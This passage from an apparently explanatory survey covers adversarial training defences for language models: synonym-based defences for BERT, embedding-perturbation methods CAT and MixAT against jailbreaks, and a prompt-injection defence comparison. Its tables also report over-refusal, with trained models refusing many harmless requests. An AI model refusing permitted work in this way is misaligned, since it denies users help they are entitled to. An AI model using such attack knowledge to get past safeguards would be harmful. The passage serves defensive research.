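| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 |

An undefended BERT scored 19.1%, so DNE lost about two thirds of its gain and ASCC lost more than half, even though the two lists were fairly similar. About 70% of the words in the defender's list were also in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list included 73% of the defender's synonyms.

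Li and colleagues' FreeLB++ uses no synonym list. It searches for harmful changes to the word vectors in any direction and places no fixed limit on their size. It scored 51.5% under the same attack, more than DNE did even when DNE had the attacker's list. DNE was slightly ahead under another attack, 42.4% to 41.8%, but the first result counts against the idea that a tight fit around known synonyms matters most.

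Randomised defences can also look stronger than they are. Li and colleagues tested SAFER, which combines a network's predictions over random synonym swaps. It scored 31.8% when it averaged the network's scores and 78.6% when it took a majority vote. Voting hides the small changes in score that guide the attack, an effect similar to gradient masking in images.

### Large language models

Attacks on chatbots are not limited to swapping synonyms. An attacker may completely rephrase a harmful request or add a long string of text to it, and no list can cover every possibility. Searching for such text during training is also very slow. Since 2024, researchers have therefore adapted the older idea of perturbing vectors inside a ball.

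Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed the vectors of a request's tokens (words or pieces of words) by up to 5% to 10% of the vectors' average length. Their method, CAT, minimises

E[ log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y | x + δ) ] − E[ log p(y′ | x′) ]

For a harmful request x, ŷ is a harmful answer and y is a refusal. Each training step searches for the perturbation δ that makes the harmful answer most likely, then trains the model to make that answer less likely and the refusal more likely. The last term trains on ordinary requests x′ and their answers y′ so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

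Training with text attacks took at least 299 times as much computation as CAT. CAT made models more resistant to several text attacks, although an attack that rewords requests still often succeeded against two of the five models. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under vector attacks and its loss under a text attack. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation comes from only four models, all versions of the same one.

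Surprisingly, the method works on text even though a small ball usually contains no other words. In a small version of BERT, the two closest tokens were 30 times as far apart as the perturbation limit used in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that perturbed vectors could change substantially and still be closest to their original token. Unlike the synonym hull, which contains every allowed attack along with much that is not text, these balls contain almost nothing that an attacker could type.

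*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It proves that, for a simplified language model, an upper bound on the error under text attacks falls as the ball used in training grows. The error itself may not fall with the bound, and a real chatbot is far more complicated than this model.

#### Perturbing around paraphrases

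MixAT moves the ball to where attacks are likely to be. In *MixAT* (2025), Dékány and colleagues first rephrased a harmful request and then perturbed the vectors of the new version. The set of inputs is

{ x′ + δ : x′ ∈ R(x), ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

where R(x) is the set of paraphrases of x. Half of the training batches used paraphrases and half the original requests, with the same kind of loss as CAT. Despite its name, MixAT does not average a request with its paraphrase. That would be hard to do word by word, since the two usually differ in length and order.

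Training with both balls and paraphrases worked better than training with either alone. On Zephyr-7B, with equally long training, at least one of the attacks succeeded on 75% of harmful requests after training with balls alone and on 77.5% after training with paraphrases alone. Alternating between the two reduced this to 22.5%, and perturbing the paraphrases reduced it to 15%.

The table compares undefended models with CAT and MixAT. Attack success is the share of 40 harmful requests on which at least one attack worked. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that each model answered in a test for excessive refusal.

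| Model | Attack success (%), undefended / CAT / MixAT | Harmless requests answered (%), undefended / CAT / MixAT |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100 / 67.5 / 15.0 | 98.8 / 50.0 / 74.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 / 95.0 / 52.5 | 99.2 / 68.8 / 55.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 90.0 / 82.5 / 25.0 | 98.0 / 48.4 / 40.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 100 / 82.5 / 12.5 | 94.4 / 73.2 / 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 / 92.5 / 15.0 | 99.2 / 52.4 / 40.4 |
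| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 / 82.5 / 7.5 | 98.8 / 42.0 / 47.2 |

MixAT was much more robust than CAT on every model, but the figure of under 20% in the paper's summary does not hold for Mistral-7B or Llama3-8B. Helpfulness also fell sharply. After training, Llama3-8B refused 60% of the harmless requests, and its score on a test of open-ended answers fell from 73.3 to 55.6. Its general knowledge hardly changed, so multiple-choice tests alone would show almost none of this loss.

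With 40 requests, each one changes the attack success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Dékány and colleagues repeated part of the test on Zephyr-7B with 240 requests, leaving out the slowest attack, and found attack success rates of 6.7% for MixAT and 56.2% for CAT. The refusal figures are less stable. Three MixAT training runs on the same model produced versions that answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the harmless requests.

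Training Zephyr-7B cost about $11 with MixAT and $20 with CAT. MixAT was cheaper because it trained for 300 steps rather than CAT's 760, although each step took about 50% longer. Adding a small share of computed text attacks to the training lowered attack success on Llama3-8B from 25% to 15%, but raised the cost from about $8 to $64.

Perturbing vectors does not always beat training on text. *SecPO* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time after training on a fixed set of text attacks, and between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time after training with six versions that perturbed vectors. The text baseline left little room for improvement, but none of the six matched it. The remaining experiments used text attacks, since text is what real attackers can supply.
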